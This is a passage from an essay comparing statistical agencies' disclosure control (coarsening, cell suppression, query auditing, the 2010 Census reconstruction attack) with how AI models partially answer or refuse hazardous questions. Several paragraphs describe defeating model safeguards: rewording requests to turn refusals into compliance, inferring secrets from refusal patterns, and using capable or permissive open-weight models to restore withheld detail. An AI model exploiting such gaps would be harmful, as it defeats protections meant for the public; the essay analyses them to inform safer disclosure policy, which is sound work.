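| The person's three most visited places | 49% | 12% |
| Four random places and times | 75% | 40% |
| Eight random places and times | 80% | 64% |

The figures for most-visited places cover only people who used their phones at least once a day on average. Coarsening almost solves the problem when a snooper knows where someone lives and works, but it does little against one who knows eight of the person's movements.

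Yin and colleagues also measured how much accuracy coarsening takes away from transport planners, who use such records to estimate how many people travel between districts. When the snooper knew only two places, the first steps of coarsening reduced the risk with little loss of accuracy. When the snooper knew four or eight movements, the first steps lost more accuracy for the same reduction in risk than later steps did. Planners lost less accuracy when they worked with larger districts, as the eight-number example would suggest.

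*Unique in the Crowd* (2013), a study of 1.5 million people, found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of resolution, so making the data ten times coarser reduces the number of unique people by only about a fifth. Larger populations do not help much either. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, three known times and places singled out 98% of people in a file of 100,000 and 93% in a file of a million.

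That result doesn't show that the census minimum of 100,000 is too low, because a census form holds far fewer facts than three months of phone records. Even a unique record can't be tied to a name until a snooper finds the right outside facts. But a threshold that works for a short record can fail badly for a long one. An expert's answer to a technical question may be more like the long record, since it gives a knowledgeable reader many details to connect.

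### When the general idea is the dangerous part

The first premise of graded disclosure is that the harmful part of an answer can be separated from the useful part. This is fairly easy for statistical agencies because the harm in their data usually lies in the specifics, but the harm in hazardous knowledge may not.

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards by their effects, such as strengthening an enemy, and also by how the information travels. Three of his six modes of travel are especially relevant to coarsening:

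- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed specifications.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out a particularly potent idea or piece of data, even if it is already public.

The other three concern examples that people can copy, what a message reveals about its sender, and the feelings a vivid description can stir up.

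Coarsening suits data hazards because it removes the specifics and leaves the rest. It works less well for idea hazards. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be enough guidance for a suitably prepared developer because "the details can be figured out". Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed at it.

The magician's trick follows the same pattern. A full answer would name the twins, say which door each one uses and give the timing to the second. Coarsening this to "we use twins" removes nearly all the detail but leaves the danger unchanged, because the rival can hire other twins and work out the timing in rehearsal. "We use two people who look alike" is no safer. The secret is safe only when the answer is as general as "the audience makes an assumption and never checks it". That happens to be the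 part that interests the psychology student, but it would not help a theatre designer who wanted to know how many hidden doors to build.

So the first premise holds for some questions and not others, depending on how general an answer has to be before it stops helping a misuser, and whether it is still useful at that level. We can't tell this by counting the details an answer leaves out.

Attention hazards are even harder to reduce by coarsening. Suppose a library has a thousand books of magic tricks, and a magician remarks that the best trick for fooling professionals is in a certain old manual. The magician has explained nothing about the trick, and anyone could already have read the manual, but a rival no longer has to search a thousand books. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm faces a similar search, because there are so many ways to do it, and that drawing attention to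 the most potent ones can make the search much shorter. A coarser remark, such as "look at the older manuals", would still help the rival narrow the search. A model that explains in general terms why one danger worries experts more than the others might likewise help someone who wants to do harm.

Bostrom's typology lists hazards without estimating how common or serious each one is, so it does not show that all general ideas are dangerous. Most general ideas are already familiar to anyone who might misuse them, and repeating one among many others adds little to that person's chance of success.

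### Who can fill in the missing detail

Even if the danger lies in the detail, coarsening fails when the misuser can restore that detail. Suppose a baker wants to share a cake recipe with amateurs without helping competitors, and so changes "40 minutes at 180 degrees" to "bake until done". A rival baker loses almost nothing, because any professional can supply the missing time and temperature, but a beginner may burn the cake.

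The baker would do better to withhold the proportions of a spice mix that took three years of tasting to get right. General expertise would give the rival only limited help in finding them, and testing each guess would mean baking another cake. The amateur could use cinnamon instead, and most of their friends would be happy with it. A good detail to remove is therefore one that most honest users don't need and that even a capable misuser would take a long time to find.

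Statistical agencies mostly withhold details that nobody can derive. However much economics a snooper knows, they can make only a rough guess at what benefit a particular neighbour receives. Hazardous knowledge more often describes how the world works, so a person with enough skill and patience can rediscover it without the original source.

The protection from a coarse answer therefore depends on the recipient's skill, and language models can now supply some of the skill a recipient lacks. A beginner can paste "bake until done" into a chatbot and ask for a temperature. Models have learned much of the routine knowledge that separates professionals from amateurs, and they already turn a general description of a program into working code. Coarse answers that rely on the misuser not knowing such things offer much less protection than they would have a few years ago.

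A detail withheld in one conversation may also come out in another, since Yuan and colleagues (2025) and Linder and colleagues (2026) both found that rewording a request could turn a refusal into compliance. Their findings concern which requests models comply with, not how well models can work out a detail that nobody has written down.

That ability probably varies with how hard it is to check a guess, as it did with the lock. A model can run a program it has written, see it fail and try again within seconds, but it needs someone to bake with a spice mix it proposes and taste the result. If so, coarsening will lose its value soonest in software, and will stay useful longer where each attempt takes materials, equipment and weeks of work. It will stay useful longest for arbitrary facts, such as a password or a stranger's income, which a model can look up if someone has published them but cannot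 derive from general knowledge.

Linder and colleagues' ratings of technical complexity show how this could mislead a developer. A misuser who has a capable model no longer needs the years of experience an answer reflects to fill in what a coarse version leaves out. A developer who considers only the person's experience might wrongly assume that they could not fill in those details, and should instead ask what the person and the model can do together.

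Honest users can also ask a model for the missing detail, so coarsening hinders them less than it used to. But if everyone can restore the detail, coarsening only adds a step. The developer can have its own model refuse the follow-up question, but a misuser can take the coarse answer to another company's model or to one that runs on their own computer. The protection is then limited by the most permissive model that can restore the detail.

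Developers could use harmless tasks to test how much protection coarsening gives. They could give beginners either a coarse answer or a full one, let half of each group use a current model, and count how many complete the task. If people with a model succeed nearly as often with the coarse answer as with the full one, withholding the detail gives little protection.

The Census Bureau faced a slower version of the same change. In its plan for the 2000 files, it said that rapid advances in computing and easier access to census data had forced it to protect the data more strictly. It kept the 100,000 minimum for areas and instead merged more of the personal categories. A developer can also make future answers coarser as models improve, but it cannot take back the ones it has already given. An answer that was vague enough to be safe when given may be all that a misuser with a better model needs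 a few years later.

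## Suppression and refusal: what a gap reveals

When coarsening would leave the danger in place, the holder can suppress the answer altogether, as a model does when it refuses a question.

A blank in a release can reveal what it was meant to hide, because readers can see where it is and what surrounds it, and they may know why someone put it there. The fourth premise of graded disclosure is that withholding a secret does not give it away, but statistical agencies have found this hard to ensure even in simple tables.

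### Which totals an agency hides

Business statistics are especially hard to protect because firms differ so much in size. If one bakery in a town is much bigger than the rest, the total number of bakery workers there is close to the number that bakery employs. US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing data that identify a particular establishment, so the bureau needs rules for deciding which totals to hide.

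The simplest rule is a minimum count. McKenna (2019), in *A History of the Economic Census and Disclosure Avoidance*, quotes a note from the bureau's first census of business, in 1930, which generally gave figures only for industries with three or more establishments. If an industry had only two, each owner could subtract their own figure from the total and learn the other's.

Even a total for three businesses may not conceal one business's figure. Suppose a town's three bakeries employ 80, 15 and 2 people, and the published total is 97. The owner of the second-largest bakery can subtract 15 from 97 and estimate that the largest employs 82, which is 2.5% too high.

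A dominance rule catches this case. It treats a total as sensitive if the largest *n* contributors account for more than *k* percent of it. If *n* is 2 and *k* is 90, the bakery total is sensitive, because the two largest bakeries employ 98% of the workers. The Census Bureau used a rule of this kind until 2002.

It then switched to the p-percent rule, which is based on how closely one firm can estimate another's figure. Under this rule, a total is sensitive if what remains after subtracting the two largest contributions is less than *p*% of the largest (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025, *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*). With *p* at 10, the bakery total is sensitive because the remainder of 2 is below the threshold of 8.

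The two rules can disagree. If the bakeries employed 46, 46 and 8 people, the dominance rule would hide the total because the top two have 92% of the workers. But either big bakery would estimate the other's workforce at 54, which is 17% too high, so the p-percent rule would allow publication.

### Recovering a hidden number

Hiding a sensitive total is called primary suppression, and it is rarely enough on its own. The example here is the bakery total in a table of employees in three invented towns.

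| | Bakeries | Breweries | Dairies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 97 | 40 | 63 | 200 |
| Brook | 30 | 55 | 35 | 120 |
| Coombe | 23 | 45 | 12 | 80 |
| Total | 150 | 140 | 110 | 400 |

If the agency blanks only the 97, anyone can recover it from Ashby's row, as 200 − 40 − 63. If the agency also blanks Ashby's dairies, the bakery column still gives the answer, as 150 − 30 − 23. Blanking Coombe's bakeries as well is still not enough, because a reader can work that figure out from Coombe's row and then use the column. The agency has to hide a fourth figure, such as Coombe's dairies. These extra blanks are called complementary suppressions.

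| | Bakeries | Breweries | Dairies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | D | 40 | D | 200 |
| Brook | 30 | 55 | 35 | 120 |
| Coombe | D | 45 | D | 80 |
| Total | 150 | 140 | 110 | 400 |

The Census Bureau prints the same letter D in both kinds of blank, so a reader cannot tell which of the four figures was sensitive.

The reader can still narrow the figures down. If Ashby's bakeries employ *x* people, the totals imply that:

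- Ashby's dairies employ 160 − *x*
- Coombe's bakeries employ 120 − *x*
- Coombe's dairies employ *x* − 85

None of these can be negative, so *x* must be between 85 and 120. Statisticians call this range the feasibility interval. In 1992 Laura Zayatz wrote the bureau's first program for checking that the interval around each hidden figure was as wide as the bureau intended. Such checks matter because a narrow range can reveal almost as much as the exact number. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a paper on database queries, calls protecting only against exact reconstruction a weak standard.

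The agency could instead have hidden the figures for Ashby's breweries, Brook's bakeries and Brook's breweries. The range would then have been 42 to 127, which is much safer, but the three extra blanks would have covered 125 employees rather than 98. The bureau's early software treated every blank as an equal loss of information, while later versions measured the loss by the size of the hidden figure.

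Suppose Coombe's council, which knows nothing about Ashby's bakeries, announces that the town's dairies employ 12 people. Then *x* − 85 = 12, so anyone can work out that *x* is 97.

Webb and colleagues describe this weakness in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from state records. Its 54 publishers follow different laws and barely coordinate. If Pennsylvania released more figures about its own businesses, those figures could expose businesses in New York. The tables have more than 3.6 million cells, and the agency suppresses over 60% of them.

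Even this protects only against people who add, subtract and scale the published figures. More sophisticated statistical methods may reveal more, so the agency also keeps the value of *p* secret. Jarmin and colleagues would prefer agencies to publish the details of their methods, partly so that outsiders can check for mistakes, and to assume that attackers will use those details.

Suppression also makes it hard to publish anything new. Webb and colleagues report that the labour agency has held back new statistics because it can't predict which previously suppressed figures they would reveal. The Census Bureau faced a similar problem in 1997, when it changed its industry codes and wanted to help users compare the old and new figures. McKenna writes that the bureau could produce comparison tables only for very large areas, and still had to hide more than was necessary.

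### The missing jobs in County Business Patterns

The best-known attempts to fill such gaps came from economists who needed the data. The Census Bureau's County Business Patterns series counts jobs by industry in every US county. Isserman and Westervelt (2006), in *1.5 Million Missing Numbers*, found that the bureau had replaced two out of every three employment figures in the 2002 edition with ranges. They used the totals to narrow each range as far as possible, then repeatedly adjusted their estimates until the industry figures added up to the sector totals and the county figures to the state totals.

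*Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns* (Eckert, Fort and colleagues, 2020) fills the gaps for every year from 1975 to 2016. In one example, Autauga County, Alabama, had 33 jobs in farming, forestry and related work in 2010, of which 27 were in forestry and logging. The bureau published only a range of 0 to 19 for the only other category in that group, but subtraction gives 6. By then the bureau was also adding a little random noise to its published figures, but even allowing for this, the hidden figure is between 4.7 and 7.3.

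Most gaps are harder to fill. Eckert and colleagues treated each year's data as a linear programming problem, finding the best solution that satisfied a large set of sums and limits. Each year had 5 to 7 million figures and took a university computing cluster about 20 minutes to solve. When several solutions fitted, the program chose the one closest to the midpoints of the bureau's ranges. Most of the estimates for hidden figures were at the midpoint, which suggests that the sums often allowed many possible values. Eckert and colleagues do not guarantee that their estimates are correct.

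Carpenter, Van Sandt and Loveridge (2022), in *Measurement error in US regional economic data*, compared estimates of this general kind with unsuppressed federal records. In fairly broad categories, the estimates understated the strength of statistical relationships by about 31% when the researchers compared places at one time, and by 50% when they also followed places over time. The results for finer categories were generally unreliable.

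So suppression protected most of these figures fairly well, but it badly hampered honest research. Unlike the noise in the income example, it can hurt the honest user more than the snooper. An economist needs roughly correct estimates of thousands of hidden figures, and errors in them distort the result. A snooper needs only one figure, which may happen to be poorly protected, like Autauga's.

In the 2017 edition, the bureau began leaving out any combination of county and industry with fewer than three establishments, without marking the gap. This protected the hidden figures better, and Eckert and colleagues could not apply their method directly. But honest users could no longer tell whether a missing industry, such as bakeries, was hidden or did not exist in that county.

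### When a refusal gives the answer away

Some databases answer questions one at a time instead of publishing tables. A program called an auditor checks each question and refuses if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a protected value. In 2005 the computer scientists Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed why letting the auditor look at the true answer before deciding can go wrong, even though it seems the obvious thing to do.

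Shmatikov gives a simple case in the lecture slides *Query Auditing*. A database holds three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses.

If the largest number were above 5, the auditor could have safely disclosed it, because the user would not know which of the three it was. But if the largest is 5, all three must be 5, because they add up to 15. The auditor would refuse only in this case, so the refusal reveals all three numbers.

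A refusal can also reveal information later. Suppose each secret number is between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses whenever an answer would place one of them within a range one unit wide. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so both must be between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third, and the auditor answers 50. That rules out the high values, so the first two numbers are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. The auditor made this mistake because it considered its earlier answers but not its earlier refusals.

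The remedy is simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse without looking at the secret data, using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The user knows these too and could have predicted the decision, so they learn nothing new about the data from it.

In the first example, the auditor would consider every set of three numbers that adds up to 15. One of those sets is three fives, where giving the largest number would reveal all three. The auditor would therefore refuse to give the largest number whatever the real values are, so a user couldn't use the refusal to tell 5, 5 and 5 from 1, 4 and 10.

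But the auditor also refuses when an answer would have been harmless, and this can happen very often. In the second example, a strict auditor would have to refuse every sum, however many numbers it included, because those numbers might all be zero. To be usable, an auditor has to accept a small chance of exposing someone.

### Refusing by topic

The magician who denied using trapdoors and mirrors, then declined to discuss twins, made the first auditor's mistake of letting the decision to refuse depend on the secret. If the rival had thought the three methods equally likely, and one of them had to be right, the refusal raised the probability of twins from one in three to certainty. A magician who declines to discuss any method, including the wrong ones, leaves that probability at one in three.

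Language models can make the same mistake when users ask whether their ideas would work. If a model corrects the ideas that wouldn't work but refuses to comment on those that would, users can infer from a refusal that an idea would work.

A pattern of refusals can reveal a secret even when each refusal covers many items. Suppose one book in a library of a thousand explains a magician's trick, and the magician will discuss any group of books that doesn't include it. A rival asks about half the library, then about half of the books that could still be the one, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find the book, because halving a thousand ten times leaves less than one.

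Graded disclosure could reveal more than a simple choice between answering and refusing, because each decision can sort secrets into three or more groups instead of two. If a developer closely matches the detail of each answer to its danger, a user who compares answers can learn which subjects are most dangerous, and that is an attention hazard.

The remedy for both policies is for the developer to set the rule by topic, before anyone considers whether a particular guess is right. Every question about how the trick works would get the same response, whether that was a refusal or the remark about an unchecked assumption. A refusal would then show only that the question belonged to a restricted topic, which the user could have predicted.

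The topic has to be broad, however. A published rule against discussing twins would be consistent but would give away the trick. The list of topics can also reveal information because the people who write it know where the hazards are, whereas a simulatable auditor's rule doesn't depend on the secret data. Listing a topic that everyone already considers dangerous reveals little, but listing an oddly specific one may direct misusers to it.

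### The case for refusing

The best argument for refusing by topic is that it is simple and predictable, and adds no detail. The first two premises of graded disclosure are that the developer can separate the harmful part of an answer from the useful part and can compare several versions. These premises often fail, and refusing by topic does not depend on them. Someone still has to draw the boundary of the topic, but they can do that once, with time to think, instead of judging a new partial answer in every conversation.

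Predictable refusals help everyone except people who intend misuse. An honest user who knows that a model will not discuss a topic can go to a colleague or a textbook instead of spending an hour rewording the question. The developer can test the policy by checking whether the model answered, whereas judging whether a partial answer revealed too much may take an expert.

Refusals also don't add up the way answers do. Someone who asks a hundred questions about a restricted topic might piece together a full answer from a hundred partial ones, but would learn no more from a hundred identical refusals than from the first.

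These are good reasons to refuse when the danger is extreme and the topic is narrow enough that few honest people need it. But refusing a whole topic is safe only because it also withholds harmless answers. In the table of towns, the agency had to hide four of the nine inner figures to protect one. If only one in ten answers about stage magic would help a rival, a magician who refuses the whole topic withholds nine harmless answers to protect the tenth. A fair comparison with graded disclosure has to count those nine answers as a loss.

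Refusal, like coarsening, gives little protection if users can get the same information from a more permissive model. Language model developers are in much the same position as the 54 publishers of employment data, since each sets its own rules and none controls what the others release.

### Removing hazardous material from training data

A refusal also needs someone to enforce it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it on their own computer. The developer is then less able to restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) points out. Some open models barely refuse in the first place. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the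 model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations.

For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried suppression during training. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and simulated practice tasks, but kept general coding. Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without these cuts, using its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

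| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also met Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier of cyber capability with an open release, since DeepSeek's model had a higher score. But the released model still solved four tasks in five. Without the cuts, the new version would have scored 57 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and the cuts removed less than 10 of those points.

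The likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding programs, and Moonshot kept the material that teaches this. The model could use that understanding to work out much of what the missing material would have taught it, as a reader uses row and column totals to work out a single missing figure in a table. The equivalent of complementary suppression would be to remove much of the coding material too, but coding is a large part of what honest users want from the model.

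The overall score may understate what the cuts achieved, because the uncut version was already close to the top of the scale, where even a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score. The score also does not show which tasks the model can no longer do. The cuts removed more risk than the 9.5-point drop suggests if those tasks were the most dangerous ones, and less if they were the easiest.

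Removing training material should work better for facts that a model cannot derive, such as the proportions of the baker's spice mix. Even then, the protection lasts only until someone gives the model the recipe or lets it search for one.

This kind of suppression has one advantage over refusal. When K3.1 Pro fails at a hacking task, the user cannot easily tell whether Moonshot removed the relevant material or the model was not good enough, so the failure reveals little about where the hazard lies. A security team that uses the model to check its own software can't tell either, and may conclude that a program is safe when the model has missed a flaw.

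## Combining releases: the reconstruction of the 2010 US Census

When the agency protected its table of towns, it could check what all the published figures revealed together. That is much harder when figures come out in separate tables, or when different people get different answers. The third premise of graded disclosure is that nobody can use what an answer releases, alone or combined with other releases, to infer what it withholds. The largest test of this premise for combined releases comes from the US Census Bureau, which tried to rebuild individual records from its own 2010 tables and has argued with critics ever since about what the attempt proved.

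### Three harmless answers

Suppose again that someone holds a secret number from 1 to 8, in this case 6. Three honest users each need one fact about it. The first wants to know which half of the range it is in, the second whether it is odd or even, and the third whether it is one of 1, 2, 5 and 6. The holder reviews each request separately and approves all three, because each answer alone leaves four possible numbers and so raises a misuser's chance of guessing correctly only from 1/8 to 1/4.

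A misuser who hears all three answers knows the number. The first leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8, the second leaves 6 and 8, and the third leaves only 6. If risk is the increase in the misuser's chance of guessing the number, the three answers together have a risk of 7/8, although each alone has a risk of 1/8 and these sum to only 3/8. In this order, the answers add 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the last adds four times as much risk as the first, although any of the three could have come last.

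Each partial answer looked worthwhile on its own, because it gave one user everything they needed at a seventh of the risk that came with revealing the number. After three answers, however, the holder has provided exactly the same benefit, at the same risk, as by announcing the number to everyone. Stopping after two would have satisfied two users at a total risk of 3/8, which is still a good trade-off, but a holder who considers each request separately has no reason to stop.

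### Subtracting one table from another

Statisticians have long known a simple version of this problem, called differencing. Suppose a firm publishes the total pay of its 40 staff, $2.4 million, and a separate table gives the total for the 39 below the director, $2.2 million. Each total covers so many people that it easily passes the p-percent rule, but subtracting one from the other reveals the director's pay, $200,000.

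*Escalation of Commitment* (Muralidhar and Ruggles, 2024) gives an example from the 2010 census. Several published tables cover the women aged 22 to 24 on one block in New York County.

| Group | Women aged 22 to 24 |
|---|---|
| All | 50 |
| White | 44 |
| White and not Hispanic | 43 |
| Asian | 5 |
| Some other race | 1 |
| Hispanic, of any race | 2 |

One of the 44 White women must be Hispanic, because 43 are not. Other tables show that none of the block's 80 Asian residents, including the five women, is Hispanic, so the second Hispanic woman must be the one of some other race. A reader now knows the race and ethnicity of all 50 women, which no single table gives.

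According to Abowd and Hawes, Fellegi recognised in the 1970s that rules for single tables are vulnerable when an agency applies them to many tables. Agencies mostly kept these rules because they were simple and fitted tight production schedules.

### Too many answers that are too accurate

An agency can make this kind of subtraction less effective by adding a small error to every figure. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved that small errors do not protect the data if a snooper gets enough answers.

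In their model, a database holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of *n* people. The snooper picks a group and asks how many of its members have a yes. The database gives a count that is wrong by at most *E*.

Suppose the snooper asks about every possible group, then finds any list of yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within *E*. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains why this list can be wrong about at most 4*E* people. If it were wrong about more, it would contain more than 2*E* false yeses or more than 2*E* false noes. For the people in the larger of these two sets, the list's count would differ from the true count by more than 2*E*. But the snooper has asked about exactly that group, and the database's answer is within *E* of both counts, so they can't be more than 2*E* apart. With 100 people and errors of up to 5, the snooper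 therefore gets at least 80 people right.

With 100 people, that attack takes about 10³⁰ questions, so nobody could carry it out. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack, which needs only some multiple of *n* questions about random groups. If a list is wrong about *d* people, its false yeses and false noes partly cancel in a random group, but its count is still typically wrong by something like √*d*. If √*d* is well above *E*, some of the questions will rule the list out. Any list that remains can be wrong about roughly *E*² people at most. In a database of a million people, errors of up to 100 in the answers would leave the snooper wrong about something like 10,000 people, or 1%.

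To stop this attack, the errors have to be about √*n*, or 1,000 in a database of a million people. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, consider errors of that size acceptable in many situations, since counts may run to several hundred thousand. But an error of 1,000 would make the figures for a village useless. Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, point to another defence, which is to allow far fewer questions than there are people in the database.

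Stopping reconstruction does not guarantee privacy either. A data holder could answer every question from a random half of the records and scale up the results. The errors would be about the size of √*n*, and no snooper could rebuild the omitted records, but the answers might reveal everything about the people in the sample.

Some kinds of question, such as simple counts in separate categories, are safe with less error than the theorem requires. But the snooper does not need to ask about anyone by name, and Cohen and colleagues report that some of them used the attack in practice to reconstruct data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to protect privacy.

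### How the Census Bureau rebuilt its own records

The Census Bureau put no such limit on the number of answers in 2010. It published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, or nearly 500 for each person.

Before making the tables, the bureau swapped some households' records between areas to protect people who stood out. It still treated the swapped file as confidential, and it released individual records only for a 10% sample, with no area smaller than 100,000 people. It applied no such minimum to the tables, many of which covered single census blocks. Blocks are the smallest areas on the bureau's maps, and some have just one resident.

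In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023, revised 2025), Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested whether the file could be reconstructed from the tables. All of them worked for the bureau, as employees or contractors, when they contributed. They used 34 tables of sex, age, race and ethnicity, 18 for blocks and 16 for tracts, which are larger.

In the simplest case, a block has only one resident, and its tables can be combined into that person's record. For one such block in Yankton, South Dakota, the first table gives the resident's race as White, a second lists a man aged 25 to 29, and a third counts no Hispanic residents.

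On a larger block, the unknowns are the numbers of residents of each kind, such as non-Hispanic Black women aged 35 to 39. Every published count is the sum of some of these unknowns, so it supplies an equation. The unknowns must also be whole numbers, and none can be negative. Abowd and colleagues used commercial software to find a set of records that satisfied all the equations, and kept the first set it found.

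The first solution found for a block may not be the right one, so the researchers also calculated the most that any two solutions for that block could differ. If this maximum was zero, there was only one solution, and it had to match the bureau's file exactly. A snooper could do this calculation too, because it uses no confidential data.

A block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, for example, has only one solution. Twelve of the residents are Black and four are White. The only man in his late sixties is White and not Hispanic, so anyone who knew that a 68-year-old man lived there could learn what the file contained about him.

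Abowd and colleagues found only one solution for each of 70% of inhabited blocks, which held 97 million people. These blocks were mostly small, averaging about 22 residents, compared with 114 in the others. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the file, and only in race or ethnicity, because two of the tables give everyone's sex and age group directly.

The 38 age groups are single years up to 21 and wider bands after that. When Abowd and colleagues compared the reconstruction with people's original census answers, 91.9% of the records matched by age group but only 46.6% by exact age.

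An earlier version of the analysis used 32 of the 34 tables and found a single solution for 65% of blocks, which held 83 million people. The two tables added later count people by race, one for all residents and the other for adults. Adding these harmless-looking tables made the records of another 14 million people certain. A reviewer could not have seen this effect by looking at those two tables alone.

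The bureau says new computing power has made such attacks practical. Muralidhar and Ruggles reply that the attack hardly needs it. They estimate that the kind of subtraction they used in New York can reconstruct the records of everyone on 88% of inhabited blocks. Their figure is higher than the bureau's, probably because the tables they used divide people into seven racial groups, while the bureau's reconstruction used 63. Jarmin and colleagues cite a state demographer who said that making such records from earlier censuses was possible but a nuisance.

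### Attaching names

The reconstructed records have no names. To simulate a snooper trying to add names, Abowd and colleagues matched the records to two other files by block, sex and age.

The first file combined data that the bureau had bought from four companies around 2010, including names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. Only 37% of its records agreed with the census about where a person lived and their sex and age group. The second file represented a snooper with perfect information. It contained each person's identity, block, sex and age from the census itself, but not their race or ethnicity.

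For each match, Abowd and colleagues attached the reconstructed race and ethnicity to the named person. They counted the match as a confirmed reidentification if that person's confidential census record agreed on every detail. They also tried the much simpler method of guessing that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity on their block.

| | Commercial data | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|
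| Records in the snooper's file | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Records matched | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Reidentifications confirmed | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Share of matches confirmed | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Share confirmed by guessing the most common race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 76.6% |

These figures are higher than those the bureau first published. In 2021 it reported confirmed reidentifications for 17% of the population using commercial data and 58% using perfect information. On the same basis, the latest figures are about 22% and 68%. John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, had already called the earlier results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

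These results look much less alarming when compared with the last row of the table. Guessing did better than the reconstruction when the attacker had commercial data, and almost as well when the attacker had perfect information.

### How much chance alone would achieve

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) had made this point first, objecting in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the bureau had never compared its results with random guessing. At the time, the bureau reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person on the same block by exact age, sex, race and ethnicity.

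Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people of random ages and sexes. They drew random combinations of age and sex, and 52.6% of these matched someone on the block. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected match rate of 40.9%, not far below the bureau's.

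They also noticed that the bureau's match rate was three times as high on large blocks as on small ones. A real reconstruction should work best on small blocks, but random guesses match most often on large ones, where almost any combination of age and sex is likely to occur.

Francis (2022) made a similar argument with the published census data in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*. He guessed the majority race and ethnicity, and argued that this was the sort of inference a census is supposed to allow, not an attack.

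Abowd and colleagues reply that Ruggles and Van Riper counted matches too generously. If a block has one 30-year-old woman, ten random guesses of "woman, 30" would all count as matches in the simulation. The bureau lets each real person match only once.

On blocks with fewer than ten people, the simulation guessed age and sex correctly in only 2.6% of cases, while the bureau matched just over 20% of its records on all four characteristics. Ruggles and Van Riper attribute the bureau's low score to the five-year age groups in the tables, since a random guess within a group finds the exact age about a fifth of the time. That explanation is fair, but it assumes that the tables had already revealed nearly everything except the exact age.

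### Reconstruction and reidentification

Another objection is that a correct match may not show which record belongs to a person. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer imagine a block with ten men, all aged 44, White and not Hispanic. A snooper with a list of their names can attach the right race to every name, and the bureau's method would confirm ten reidentifications. But the ten records are identical, so the snooper cannot tell which record belongs to whom. If the census also recorded a different family relationship for each man, the snooper would have only a one in ten chance of giving a particular man the right one.

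Reconstruction therefore works best where people are alike in what the snooper wants to learn. Its success is a poor measure of the success of reidentification, which works best where people differ in what the snooper already knows.

Muralidhar and Ruggles calculate that just 17.4% of people are the only person on their block with their sex and age group, and argue that nobody could prove a match for the rest. They also call the bureau's confirmation circular. The reconstructed records contain no identities, so the bureau copies each identity from the snooper's file and then checks it against the census.

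This criticism is right about identity, but the bureau also checked whether the snooper had learned the named person's race and ethnicity. For the ten identical men, the snooper has learned both without needing to know which record is whose. It is harder to say whether the census exposed these men or only described their neighbourhood.

Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) repeats the general point that many databases can fit the same statistics. The objection stands for exact ages, but the bureau has proved that, with ages grouped, only one reconstruction fits the tables for 70% of blocks.

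### People who differ from their neighbours

The bureau's best reply starts from the same distinction between exposing a person and describing a neighbourhood. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of the people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, were White. Anyone can therefore guess that a particular resident is White, and could do so just as confidently if she had never filled in the form. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach only if a snooper could not have made it without the person's own record in the tables.

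They therefore looked at the 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block, who were the only ones there of their sex and age group, and whose block had only one solution. With perfect information, the snooper matched 2.4 million of them and was right for 95.2% of those. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity was right for 2.5%, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was right for 20.2%.

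This is strong evidence that the tables exposed some people. The critics' simulations can't explain it, because random guessing does badly for these people. But the snooper was right about only 2.3 million people, less than 1% of the population.

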